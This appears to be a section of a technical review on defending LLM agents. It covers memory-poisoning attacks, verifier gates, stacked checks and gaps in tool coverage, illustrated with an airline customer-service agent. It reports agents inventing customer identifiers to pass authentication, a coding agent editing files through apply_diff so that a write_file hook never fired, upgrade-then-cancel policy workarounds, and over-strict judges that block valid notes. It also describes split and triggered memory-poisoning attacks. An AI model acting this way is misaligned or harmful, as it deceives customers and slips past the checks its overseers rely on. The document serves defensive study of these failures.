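### Does the conversation support the note?

Agents also store false facts without any attacker, simply by misreading a conversation. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, have a language model rate how well the context $c$ supports a proposed note $m$, from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported). The model does this $K$ times, and the gate stores the note only if the average reaches a threshold $\tau$:

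$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k \ge \tau$$

The recommended settings are five ratings and a threshold of 0.7. Zhang and Li tested the gate on equal numbers of true facts and altered versions of them. On short synthetic texts, the gate kept all the true facts and cut the share of false facts in memory from 50% to 1.2%. On two sets of real conversations, the share fell only to 34.1% and 36.7%. The gate stored about 15 of 50 false facts from the first set and 22 of 41 from the second. It also rejected 42% of the true facts in the first set.

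These results are for a model with 32 billion parameters, and two of the other three models did better on both sets. But in the test on real conversations, Zhang and Li had already put the true facts in memory, where the gate could compare them with each new claim. That made the test easier than normal use, in which an agent often has nothing to compare a new fact with.

On the synthetic texts, increasing the number of ratings per fact from one to ten improved precision by at most two percentage points. Five ratings took about 340 milliseconds per fact, compared with 75 for one.

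A check that compares new notes with stored facts also needs a rule for conflicts. If memory lists a preference for window seats and the customer now asks for aisle seats, the new note is a legitimate update. A check that rejected every contradiction would keep the old preference forever, and a false note could block a later true one. For preferences, the customer's latest explicit statement should replace the earlier one.

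In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) tested support checks on 391 notes that memory systems had written from long conversations. The conversations didn't support 78 of the notes, but the checks still admitted 59% to 90% of those, depending on the model and method.

Checking a note is difficult partly because the evidence for it may be scattered. For about half the notes in a slightly larger sample, the passages the memory writer cited weren't enough to support the note. A wider search of the earlier conversation found the missing support for about 60% of those notes. A gate that reads only the cited passages will therefore reject many valid notes.

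A note can also combine true facts into a false claim. Suppose a customer mentions a knee operation and separately asks for an aisle seat. A note that the customer needs an aisle seat because of the operation adds a cause that nobody stated, and also stores medical information. Checking each fact separately would miss the invented cause. But more detailed checking can lead a verifier to reject valid notes. When Liu and Zhao asked the verifier to confirm four additional true details, one model's admission rate for valid notes fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and another's fell from 97.4% to 35.5%, while a third model's rate barely changed.

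Notes can also change meaning later, when the system rewrites and merges them. For the airline, "plans to ask for a fee waiver" could become "has a fee waiver". In one series, the share of notes that misstated whether something was planned, uncertain or done rose from 15.8% at first writing to 78.1% by the fourth round. The set of notes also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. A sensible precaution is to keep the customer's exact words and write each new summary from them instead of from the previous summary.

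All these checks test whether the source supports the note. If the remarks field lists the customer as exempt from fees, a note recording that exemption will pass.

### Did the recorded procedure work?

A learned procedure needs evidence that it succeeded. Otherwise, the agent may save the steps of a failed task, or of one that succeeded by luck. In Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard*, a verifier scores each finished run on four criteria:

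- whether the agent completed the task
- whether the evidence in the run is consistent
- whether the actions executed properly
- whether the lesson applies to other tasks

It uses only what the agent could observe, such as error messages and public test results. For each criterion, the verifier assigns probabilities to scores $v$ from 1 to 5. By default, the overall score is the average over the four criteria, with more readings of the run if the result is uncertain:

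$$R = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} \mathbb{E}_j\!\left[\frac{v-1}{4}\right]$$

A memory becomes active only if $R$ is at least 0.70 and a separate confidence score is at least 0.60. The system rejects other memories or keeps them as provisional, and it can store a failure as a warning against repeating the mistake. The scores stay attached to each memory, so they also affect which memories the agent retrieves and which it keeps when memories conflict. The system gives records less weight as they age and eventually archives them.

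Wang and colleagues tested MemGuard with four models on four benchmarks, and MemGuard had the highest success rate in all 16 combinations. On web tasks in WebArena, it scored 5.3 to 7.9 points above ReasoningBank, the strongest earlier memory system in the comparison. A filter that used the verifier once and then discarded the scores produced most of that gain for three of the four models. On terminal tasks, the filter added at most 1.3 points, while the full system, which keeps the scores, added about 3. Keeping the scores therefore seems useful, though how useful depends on the task.

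In a check against the benchmarks' own results, the verifier accepted 9.3% of failed runs as successes. In a separate audit, provisional status and the later checks stopped 38 of 60 wrongly accepted memories before they became active.

An agent can complete a task while violating policy. If it upgrades a ticket to business class and then cancels it, a verifier that checks only whether the cancellation succeeded might approve the workaround as a reusable procedure. The airline should check the whole run against its domain policy before saving the procedure. Dash and colleagues point out another risk when agents refine their own procedures, which is that each run without an error makes a bad step look better tested.

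Expiry should depend on what the note contains. The airline might keep a seat preference until the customer changes it, but a waiver for one disrupted trip should expire with that trip.

### Authority that depends on the source

A label that records where a note came from can also limit what the note may lead an agent to do. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that systems should base a note's authority on its origin, because an attacker can manipulate the two signals that most other defences use.

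A verifier can check a memory write's content and its lineage, the record of which notes led to which, but both can mislead. An attacker can choose harmless wording, or the agent may unintentionally make a hostile page look harmless by summarising it in its own neutral prose. Lineage can mislead because a summary may lose the link to its source, or a trusted tool may repeat a value that an attacker supplied, so that the value appears to come from the tool. An attacker can also plant the same claim in several places to make it look confirmed.

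Louck's system assigns authority when the agent writes the note, according to the channel the information arrived through. Content from an untrusted source can't justify a consequential action unless two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user authorises that exact action. The agent's own notes may inform an answer, while information from the user or an authenticated tool may also support an action. As in PACT, anything derived from several sources takes the lowest trust level among them, so rewriting a note never raises its authority.

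A model checker explored all 3,270 reachable states of a small formal version, with three memory slots and up to two sessions, and found no violation. For gates based on content or lineage, it found a sequence of steps that led to a forbidden action. "Unsound" in this argument means that at least one such sequence exists, and the experiments give an idea of how often the attacks work. They used eight models:

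| Basis for trusting a note | Direct attacks that succeeded | Attacks that disguised the source |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% |
| Content | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% |
| Origin | 0% | 0% |

In a smaller test of stricter content filtering, a judge model stopped every disguised attack only at a setting that also blocked every legitimate action. A stricter lineage rule, which refused notes with an unclear history, still allowed 74% of the attacks that passed through a trusted tool.

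Louck built the versions of the competing defences, so the exact gaps are less certain than the general result. The origin rule's score of zero is also nearly automatic, because the test counts the same actions that the rule forbids. In practice, the rule depends on correct labels, and content gets the wrong label if an attacker controls a channel that the system trusts. Untrusted notes can still influence what the agent tells the user, because the rule restricts only actions.

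Louck treats the user as a trusted source, which suits a personal assistant acting for its owner. The airline would have to change this part of the scheme because its users are customers, who can be the authority on their seat preferences but not on fees. The label on a note should therefore determine which decisions the note may affect. A customer's statement can influence seat selection, but fee decisions should ignore memory and use the fares system's current record.

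Labels also help with cleaning up after a mistake, which is much easier when notes are small and have separate sources. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes LinEra, a system that deletes every note derived from a deleted source. Deleting 1% of conversation turns removed 73.0% of the derived notes when LinEra summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it wrote notes from four turns at a time.

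### Why a check on one note can miss the harm

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,227 test cases at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, one harmful record contains the whole false claim. At the second, the attacker splits the claim across several records that look ordinary. At the hardest, a record has no effect until a particular kind of request arrives. The table gives the share of cases in which planted memory corrupted the agent's later behaviour, averaged over ten models.

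| Defence | All cases | Single record | Split across records | Triggered later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.55% | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Consistency check when writing | 20.09% | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Judge model when writing | 17.84% | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 52.42% | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% |
| Combined defences | 10.7% | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

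The consistency check removed about 90% of the single-record corruption, but only a little over half of the split cases and under two-thirds of the triggered ones. The models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash but none of the newest, so the rates may differ for newer models.

A check at write time sees one note $m$. The harm depends on the later request $q$ and on the whole set of notes that the agent retrieves for it. If $h = 1$ means harmful behaviour, a split attack has the form

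$$h(q, \{m_1\}) = h(q, \{m_2\}) = 0, \qquad h(q, \{m_1, m_2\}) = 1$$

In the airline example, the agent might record that members of a certain club pay no fees, and weeks later record that this customer is a member. The two notes grant an exemption only when combined. A gate strict enough to reject both would also reject many ordinary notes.

In a triggered case, there is only one note, but its effect depends on the request:

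$$h(q_{\text{ordinary}}, \{m\}) = 0, \qquad h(q_{\text{trigger}}, \{m\}) = 1$$

A false note about fees has no effect while the customer is choosing a seat. It matters only when a fee comes up, but the gate has to accept or reject the note before then. To confirm that the planted records caused the harm, Gao and colleagues removed them from what the agent retrieved and reran the corrupted cases. Between 89% and 96% of the responses then became correct.

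### Checking again at retrieval

When the agent retrieves its notes, the software has access to both the request and the set of notes that will appear together. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) describes checking each note's scope, policy and lifecycle before the note enters the prompt. For the airline, this means confirming that the note belongs to the logged-in customer, that its type is allowed for the current task, and that it hasn't expired or been replaced.

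Such a check could use a record like this:

```json
{
  "customer": "C1842",
  "type": "seat_preference",
  "value": "aisle",
  "source": "customer_message",
  "customer_words": "remember that I like aisle seats",
  "may_affect": ["seat_selection"],
  "status": "active"
}
```

The software should fill in the note's customer, source and permitted uses, because the model could get these wrong too. The agent can then use the note to suggest an aisle seat when the customer next books a flight. If the customer asks about a cancellation fee, the software leaves the note out because a seat preference has no bearing on fees.

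Checking each note separately doesn't solve the split case. The survey by Lin and colleagues describes MemGov, which tests a set of retrieved notes against rules about which notes are compatible. Someone has to write those rules, so MemGov can miss combinations that nobody anticipated. If a fee exemption gets into memory despite the write check, the gate on the payment tool should still read the fee from the fares system. The agent then couldn't waive the fee, though it might wrongly tell the customer that none applies.

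### What the checks cost when nothing is wrong

Most customers aren't attacking the airline, so the checks' effect on ordinary conversations matters too. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured this effect on five long conversations with no planted content. Each setup answered 255 questions and ran three times.

| Defence | Wrongly blocked | Change in accuracy, in points | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
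| Pattern matching on incoming text | 0% of turns | +0.7 | 0% |
| Source check | 0% of turns | +0.8 | 0% |
| Judge model when writing | 0.4% of turns | +4.7 | 1.5% |
| Judge model at retrieval | 2.2% of retrieved notes | +0.6 | 3.0% |
| All four | 0.4% of turns and 1.3% of notes | +4.7 | 4.5% |

None of the defences caused a detectable loss of accuracy, but the margins of error were 2.4 to 4.6 points, so a small loss is possible. The 4.7-point gain probably isn't a real benefit. Blocking even one turn changes which notes the system extracts afterwards, and chance differences between memory stores moved accuracy on one conversation by up to 9 points.

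Some of the damage also didn't show up in accuracy. The judge at retrieval withheld at least one note from 14.9% of questions. In a sample of 50 withheld notes, only two gave any reason for suspicion, while 26 were relevant to the question. Withholding those 26 made a correct answer wrong in only three cases. The judge saw neither the question nor the conversation that the note came from. Giving it both might reduce these errors but would use more tokens.

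An earlier version of the study reported that this judge lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that about two-thirds of the loss came from using a different model to answer the questions.

The source check appeared to have no downside partly because every turn in these conversations counted as coming from the user, so the check could never block one. An agent that learns useful facts from documents and tool results would lose some of them under the same rule. Stricter support checks can also lose more facts. ConsistencyGate, for example, rejected 42% of true facts. For the airline, the loss should be small because a seat preference comes directly from the customer and fits a fixed field. If the gate rejects the preference by mistake, the agent can ask the customer again, but it must not claim to have saved it.

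## Do the checks lead to tasks completed safely, and what do they cost?

An airline could install every check described so far and stop every forbidden cancellation, but still have a low safe success rate because most customers didn't get what they came for. The most pessimistic evidence comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), in which the verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but safe success stayed below 5% in most settings.

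They ran two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, with three architectures:

- In Tool-Calling, the model acts without any check.
- In Triad, one model plays three roles. It plans the next step, writes the tool call or reply, and then approves or rejects what it wrote, using general rules of thumb.
- Triad-Safety works the same way, but the verifier's prompt also contains the domain's policy rules.

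Running every combination three times produced 2,970 episodes. After a rejection, the acting model received the verifier's criticism and tried again. After three rejections in one turn, the software ran the last proposal anyway. An audit script then searched the logs for changes made before an identity check, changes made without the customer's confirmation, and invented identifiers.

The table gives the share of tasks completed, with the share completed safely in brackets.

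| Model and domain | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.7%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% (0.0%) | 20.0% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 26.0% (5.3%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (4.4%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

Triad and Triad-Safety made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as Tool-Calling and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Token use rose more than the number of calls because the planner's and verifier's messages stay in the context of later calls. Sah and colleagues call this overhead the verifier tax, but part of it comes from the planner, and they didn't test a verifier without a planner.

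### What the low rates show

Safe success was already between 0% and 2.6% without a verifier, and it was no lower with one in any of the eight comparisons. Overall success rose or fell by at most 3.4 points.

The recovery rates also look worse than they are. Recovery here means completing the task after a block, safely or not. Sah and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-20B recovered in 21% of its airline tasks but almost none of its retail tasks. With a verifier, it completed only 23% to 25% of airline tasks overall, so 21% is close to its normal rate. The near-zero retail figure is based on three rejections. After rejections of another type, the model completed about 17% of its retail tasks, compared with 20% to 21.5% overall.

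Pooling all the runs with a verifier gives a similar picture:

| What happened in the run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rejection and no tool error | 21.3% |
| Rejection only | 18.7% |
| Tool error only | 13.1% |
| Both | 7.7% |

These groups mix models and domains, and harder tasks probably get more rejections, so the blocks don't explain all of the differences. Still, tool errors such as malformed calls seem to have done more damage than the verifier did.

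Running the last proposal after three rejections hardly affected the results. It happened in 28 episodes, under 1.5% of those with a verifier, and only one of them ended in success.

The size of the models matters more. Both completed fewer than 30% of tasks even when nothing blocked their actions, so a verifier had few successful runs to make safe. A verifier that shares the actor's weights may also make the same mistakes. In a separate set of retail runs, raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 increased GPT-OSS-20B's success rate only from 3.2% to 5.2%, and allowing up to 80 turns brought no further gain. Those rates are oddly low, given that the same model completed about 21% of retail tasks in the main experiment with a 15-turn limit. Sah and colleagues point to randomness in the simulated customer, but a gap that large makes all the absolute figures less reliable.

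The audit may also be too strict. Sah and colleagues present one airline run as an example of good recovery. The customer claims to have bought a basic economy ticket ten hours ago, but the record shows the purchase was more than 24 hours ago. The verifier blocks the refund, and the agent explains the rule and transfers the customer to a person. GPT-OSS-20B produced this run with Triad-Safety, but the results list no safe successes for that combination. Unless the run came from a different batch, the audit must have counted it as a violation.

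### Did blocked agents find other unsafe routes?

Dantas and colleagues attribute the low safe success rate to what agents do after a block. They think an agent that can't take the direct route invents a user identifier to get past authentication, the monitor blocks that too, and the agent keeps inventing more identifiers until it is stuck.

The experiment doesn't support this. In the example that Sah and colleagues describe, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. This happened in Tool-Calling, which has no verifier, so nothing had blocked the agent beforehand. Invented identifiers were common, and the audit found identifier violations in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes.

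The verifier was also unlikely to stop such a lookup. Its prompt required it to approve every tool that searches for an identity, because the agent needs those tools to authenticate anyone. The 94% interception rate, which also comes from GPT-OSS-20B in retail, therefore presumably leaves out most of the invented identities.

Agents didn't usually keep trying after a block. Over 95% of the 2,414 series of rejections contained only one. In the 28 episodes that reached three rejections, the verifier gave the same reason each time, so the agent was repeating one mistake.

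Dantas and colleagues also hypothesize that blocks might do lasting harm because models rarely see refused actions in training. A block would put the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it makes more errors, and each error would lead to another unfamiliar situation. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, the number of mistakes over $T$ steps could then grow like $T^2\varepsilon$ instead of $T\varepsilon$. Nobody has tested this on agents. The small gap between runs with a rejection and runs without one is weak evidence against it, at least for short tasks.

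Sah and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool result. This is a provenance check like those described for tool calls.

### Why checks raised success elsewhere

Weak models can benefit from checks. The gates that Reddy and colleagues wrote raised gpt-4o-mini's success by about 12 points. *NOMOS* reports a similar result for an agent with 26 billion parameters, not much larger than GPT-OSS-20B. With its gate, safe success rose from 32.4% to 47.6% in airline and from 41.0% to 47.8% in retail. Ordinary success in retail stayed flat, but the number of successful runs containing a violation fell from 52 of 239 to 11 of 229. Most of the retail gain depends on requiring a separate "yes" for every change. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, safe success rises only from 47.1% to 47.8%.

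*PolicyGuard* counts 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones where the agent should refuse the request, so an agent that never changed anything could score up to 48%. With the NOMOS gate, Llama-3.3-70B's safe success rose from 18.4% to 46.8%, but it made only 28 changes in 250 runs. At least 89 of its 117 successful runs must therefore have involved no change. This is a real improvement over making forbidden changes, but the score is weak evidence of how well the agent serves customers who are entitled to a change.

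The quality of the verifier matters a great deal, and a poor judge model can be worse than no check. *NOMOS* compares several verifiers on the same airline tasks with the same agent. With no check, the agent solved 20% of tasks in all five attempts. It solved 32% with the compiled rules and 38% with a judge model that read the conversation, but only 16% when the judge was a model on the company's own servers. A poor judge may also be part of what went wrong in Triad.

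A check's effect also depends on what it is attached to. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) describes two ways to enforce the rule that an agent must verify the customer before changing anything. The first design tried to infer which phase the conversation had reached. It let through about as many unauthorised changes as no gate (4.4% against 4.3%), and the agent completed only 20.0% of tasks, down from 46.2%. The second tested the precondition at each tool that writes data. None of its 467 changes came before verification, and the agent completed 49.0% of tasks.

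Giving a reason with the block probably helps, as the experiments on rejection messages suggested, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Triad also gave its actor a reason.

Having a verified plan to return to after a block may matter more. He and colleagues ran the same four models under three systems that mainly judge or block individual actions, and under Soteria, which also gives the agent a verified plan. The three systems increased the share of tasks completed safely, compared with unguarded agents, in 7 of 12 comparisons on airline tasks but only 1 of 12 on retail tasks. Unguarded, Claude Opus 4.6 safely completed 46.5% of retail tasks. This share fell to between 29.8% and 38.6% with the three systems and nearly doubled with Soteria. These results come from single runs, and Soteria's plan also made Opus more willing to act, so recovery after a block explains only part of the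 difference.

No study has varied these factors one at a time. The evidence is strongest for verifier quality, because the comparison in *NOMOS* kept the agent and the tasks the same.

### How the 2026 review grades the evidence

Dantas and colleagues graded nine of the field's main claims with GRADE, a scale from medicine whose levels are High, Moderate, Low and Very Low. Each claim starts at High and loses one level each for weak study methods, conflicting results, test domains too narrow to generalise from, and too little data. Very Low means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

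| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | 16 agents, 2,000 test cases | Moderate |
| Models write well-formed temporal logic over 90% of the time | At least four studies | Moderate |
| Only 24.8% to 34.2% of PDDL translations keep the meaning | One benchmark | Very Low |
| Runtime enforcement reaches 100% conformance in closed domains | Two studies | Very Low |
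| Static checks find faulty workflow graphs in under a second | One study, 18 workflows | Very Low |
| A probabilistic monitor can warn up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, without false alarms | One study, two domains | Very Low |
| Enforcement lowers safe success | Sah and colleagues only | Very Low |
| Self-criticism improves plans by about 20% | One study | Very Low |
| Models write correct Dafny proofs 86% of the time | One study | Very Low |

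The claim about enforcement was graded down three levels, to the lowest grade, because of weak methods, a narrow domain and too little data. Even that grade is too high, because safe success didn't fall in the experiment behind the claim. Dantas and colleagues cite two other benchmarks with a similar gap between acting safely and completing tasks safely. In one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while obeying every safety constraint, but that test had no verifier blocking its actions.

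The grades are approximate. GRADE normally starts observational evidence at Low, and Dantas and colleagues note that a stricter reader could lower every rating by one level. One reviewer selected the 38 studies. When three of the team later screened 37 records from a repeated search, they agreed on 11 relevant papers that the review had missed. The review also omits the work by Reddy and colleagues, He and colleagues, and the NOMOS developers, so its grades don't reflect the main evidence that checks can raise success.

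### What happens when checks add up

Suppose that each check wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate actions. An airline conversation with four tool calls and five checks on each call runs 20 checks. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a clean run is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{20} \approx 18\%$$

If each check wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate actions, and these errors are independent, a task with 60 checks has a 45% chance of at least one wrongful block. To keep that chance at 1% with 20 checks, each check could wrongly block only about one legitimate action in 2,000.

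A false block interrupts a run but doesn't always make it fail. A live agent can often ask the customer for a missing confirmation and try again, as the replay of NOMOS's rules suggested.

Stacking looks much better for violations that slip through. Three checks that each miss 10% of violations would together miss

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.1\%$$

if their errors are independent. If all three miss the same cases, they still miss 10%, and the airline has paid for two checks that add nothing. Most real stacks fall somewhere between. For two checks with miss rate $m$ and correlation $\rho$ between their misses, the joint miss rate is

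$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

With $m$ = 10% and a moderate correlation of 0.3, this is 3.7%, nearly four times the independent figure of 1%.

Correlation between checks also reduces the total number of false blocks. If 20 checks all wrongly block the same 1% of runs, together they wrongly block 1% of runs, whereas independent checks would wrongly block about 18%. Assuming independence therefore overstates both false blocks and protection.

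Checks are more likely to fail independently when they use different evidence. A rule that reads the booking record and a judge that reads the customer's reply are unlikely to make the same mistake, but two judges built on the same model may well do so. Combining the memory defences described earlier worked better than using any one of them alone, but still let some attacks through.

### When every step passes but the result is forbidden

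A gate that looks at one action at a time can approve every action in a forbidden sequence. If $\varphi$ is the rule for a single action and $\Phi$ the rule for the whole run, then

$$\varphi(a_1) \land \dots \land \varphi(a_n) \;\not\Rightarrow\; \Phi(a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

A check on each call can miss problems caused by several calls together. Refunds that are each under the approval limit can exceed it in total. Upgrading a ticket and then cancelling it can get around a rule that neither call breaks by itself. The order of permitted steps can also make a task impossible. In τ²-bench's retail domain, an agent may modify an order only once, so an agent that changes the items first can no longer correct the delivery address. *NOMOS* reports that agents made this mistake with and without the gate, since changing the items is permitted and a check on that call alone wouldn't block it.

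Small risks also add up over many steps. If each step has a 1% chance of an undetected violation, and the steps are independent, a 50-step task has a 39% chance of containing at least one. So an error rate that is tolerable for a short customer-service conversation may be too high for an agent that works all day.

To catch forbidden sequences, the airline needs the call logs, running totals and plan checks described earlier.

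### Every route to the action

A check protects a record only if it covers every tool that can change the record. In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, the developer Markus Eisele describes how easy it is to miss one. He wanted a coding agent to edit source code and tests but leave the application's configuration alone, so he attached a hook to the `write_file` tool. The agent completed the task correctly, but the log showed that it had made both edits with `apply_diff`, which changes files by applying a patch and did not trigger the hook.

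Nothing harmful happened, because both edits were to permitted files. Eisele extended the hook to four editing tools, but the hook then blocked a permitted edit because the tool's arguments arrived in a different field from the documented one. The hook also has to work out where a file's path leads before deciding whether to allow an edit, because a link inside a permitted folder can point to the configuration file. Even after these fixes, the agent could have changed any file with a shell command.

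The compiled rules of *NOMOS* had the same gap. Of the 40 retail violations that got past the gate, 14 were changes made without the required confirmation. Nine of those were calls to `modify_user_address`, which the confirmation rule didn't cover. Another four changed the address on an order, relying on the same "yes" as one of those nine calls.

Guarding `cancel_booking` is useless if the airline also has a general `update_booking` tool that can set the status to "cancelled". The rule is safest in the database, because every tool has to go through it. Where that isn't possible, the airline should list every tool that can write to bookings, payments or notes, and block any new tool until someone has assigned checks to it. After test runs, it should also compare the database changes with the gate's log. A change with no matching verdict came through a route that nobody had thought of.

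### Tuning the stack

Cheap checks should usually run first. Let check $A$ cost $c_A$ and reject a share $r_A$ of calls, and likewise for $B$. If the rejections are independent, running $A$ first is cheaper when

$$\frac{c_A}{r_A} < \frac{c_B}{r_B}$$

A rule that takes microseconds nearly always does better in this comparison than a judge that takes seconds. In the airline tests of *NOMOS*, the gate took about 3 microseconds per decision and blocked about two-thirds of the proposed changes, so a judge placed behind it would have had only the remaining third to check. Runs averaged 21.3 seconds with the gate and 20.1 without it, a far smaller delay than the judge's.

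Before the stack blocks anything, the airline should run all of it in dry-run mode on ordinary conversations. Logging every check's verdict on the same calls shows which checks overlap and whether they miss the same violations. The sample has to be large. A check that wrongly blocks none of 300 legitimate calls could still have a false-block rate of about 1%, and ruling out a rate of one in 2,000 takes about 6,000 calls. A dry run also can't test a rule if the conversations never call its tool. *NOMOS* had no calls to test one of its 40 links between rules and tools, and reports that link as unobserved instead of passed.

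The test conversations also have to be representative. Reddy and colleagues' gates raised success by 30 points on eight tasks chosen because they involve errors the gates target, but by only 12.4 points on the full benchmark.

Each check then needs its own audit, because an average over the stack can hide a bad one. The basic measure is precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct rejections}}{\text{all rejections}}$$

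The baggage gate that Reddy and colleagues tested had a precision of only 5%. Precision doesn't count missed violations, so auditors also need to sample the calls that a check allowed. They need to compare calls with the policy and the facts, because another set of rules may contain the same mistake, as happened with cabin upgrades in *NOMOS*. They also need to repeat the audit when the agent model changes, because a stronger model may trigger checks for different reasons.

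Some checks don't have to block the agent's actions. ProbGuard, a system in Dantas and colleagues' review, uses past runs to estimate how likely the agent's current state is to lead to a violation, and intervenes when the risk gets too high. In tests with household agents, it cut unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agents completed 80.4% of tasks. Dantas and colleagues suggest using warnings for most risks and hard blocks for violations that are both severe and certain. Their suggestion is plausible, but no study in their review compares warnings with hard blocks on the same tasks.

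How strict a check should be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a check estimates a probability $p$ that an action is a violation, a false block costs $B$ and a missed violation costs $H$, blocking is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{B}{B + H}$$

If a wrongful refund costs the airline $310 and a false block costs $5 of staff time, the airline should stop the refund and ask a person whenever $p$ is above about 1.6%. For a seat preference, where either mistake might cost $1, the threshold is 50%. These thresholds work only if the probabilities are accurate, which the airline should check against its labelled conversations.
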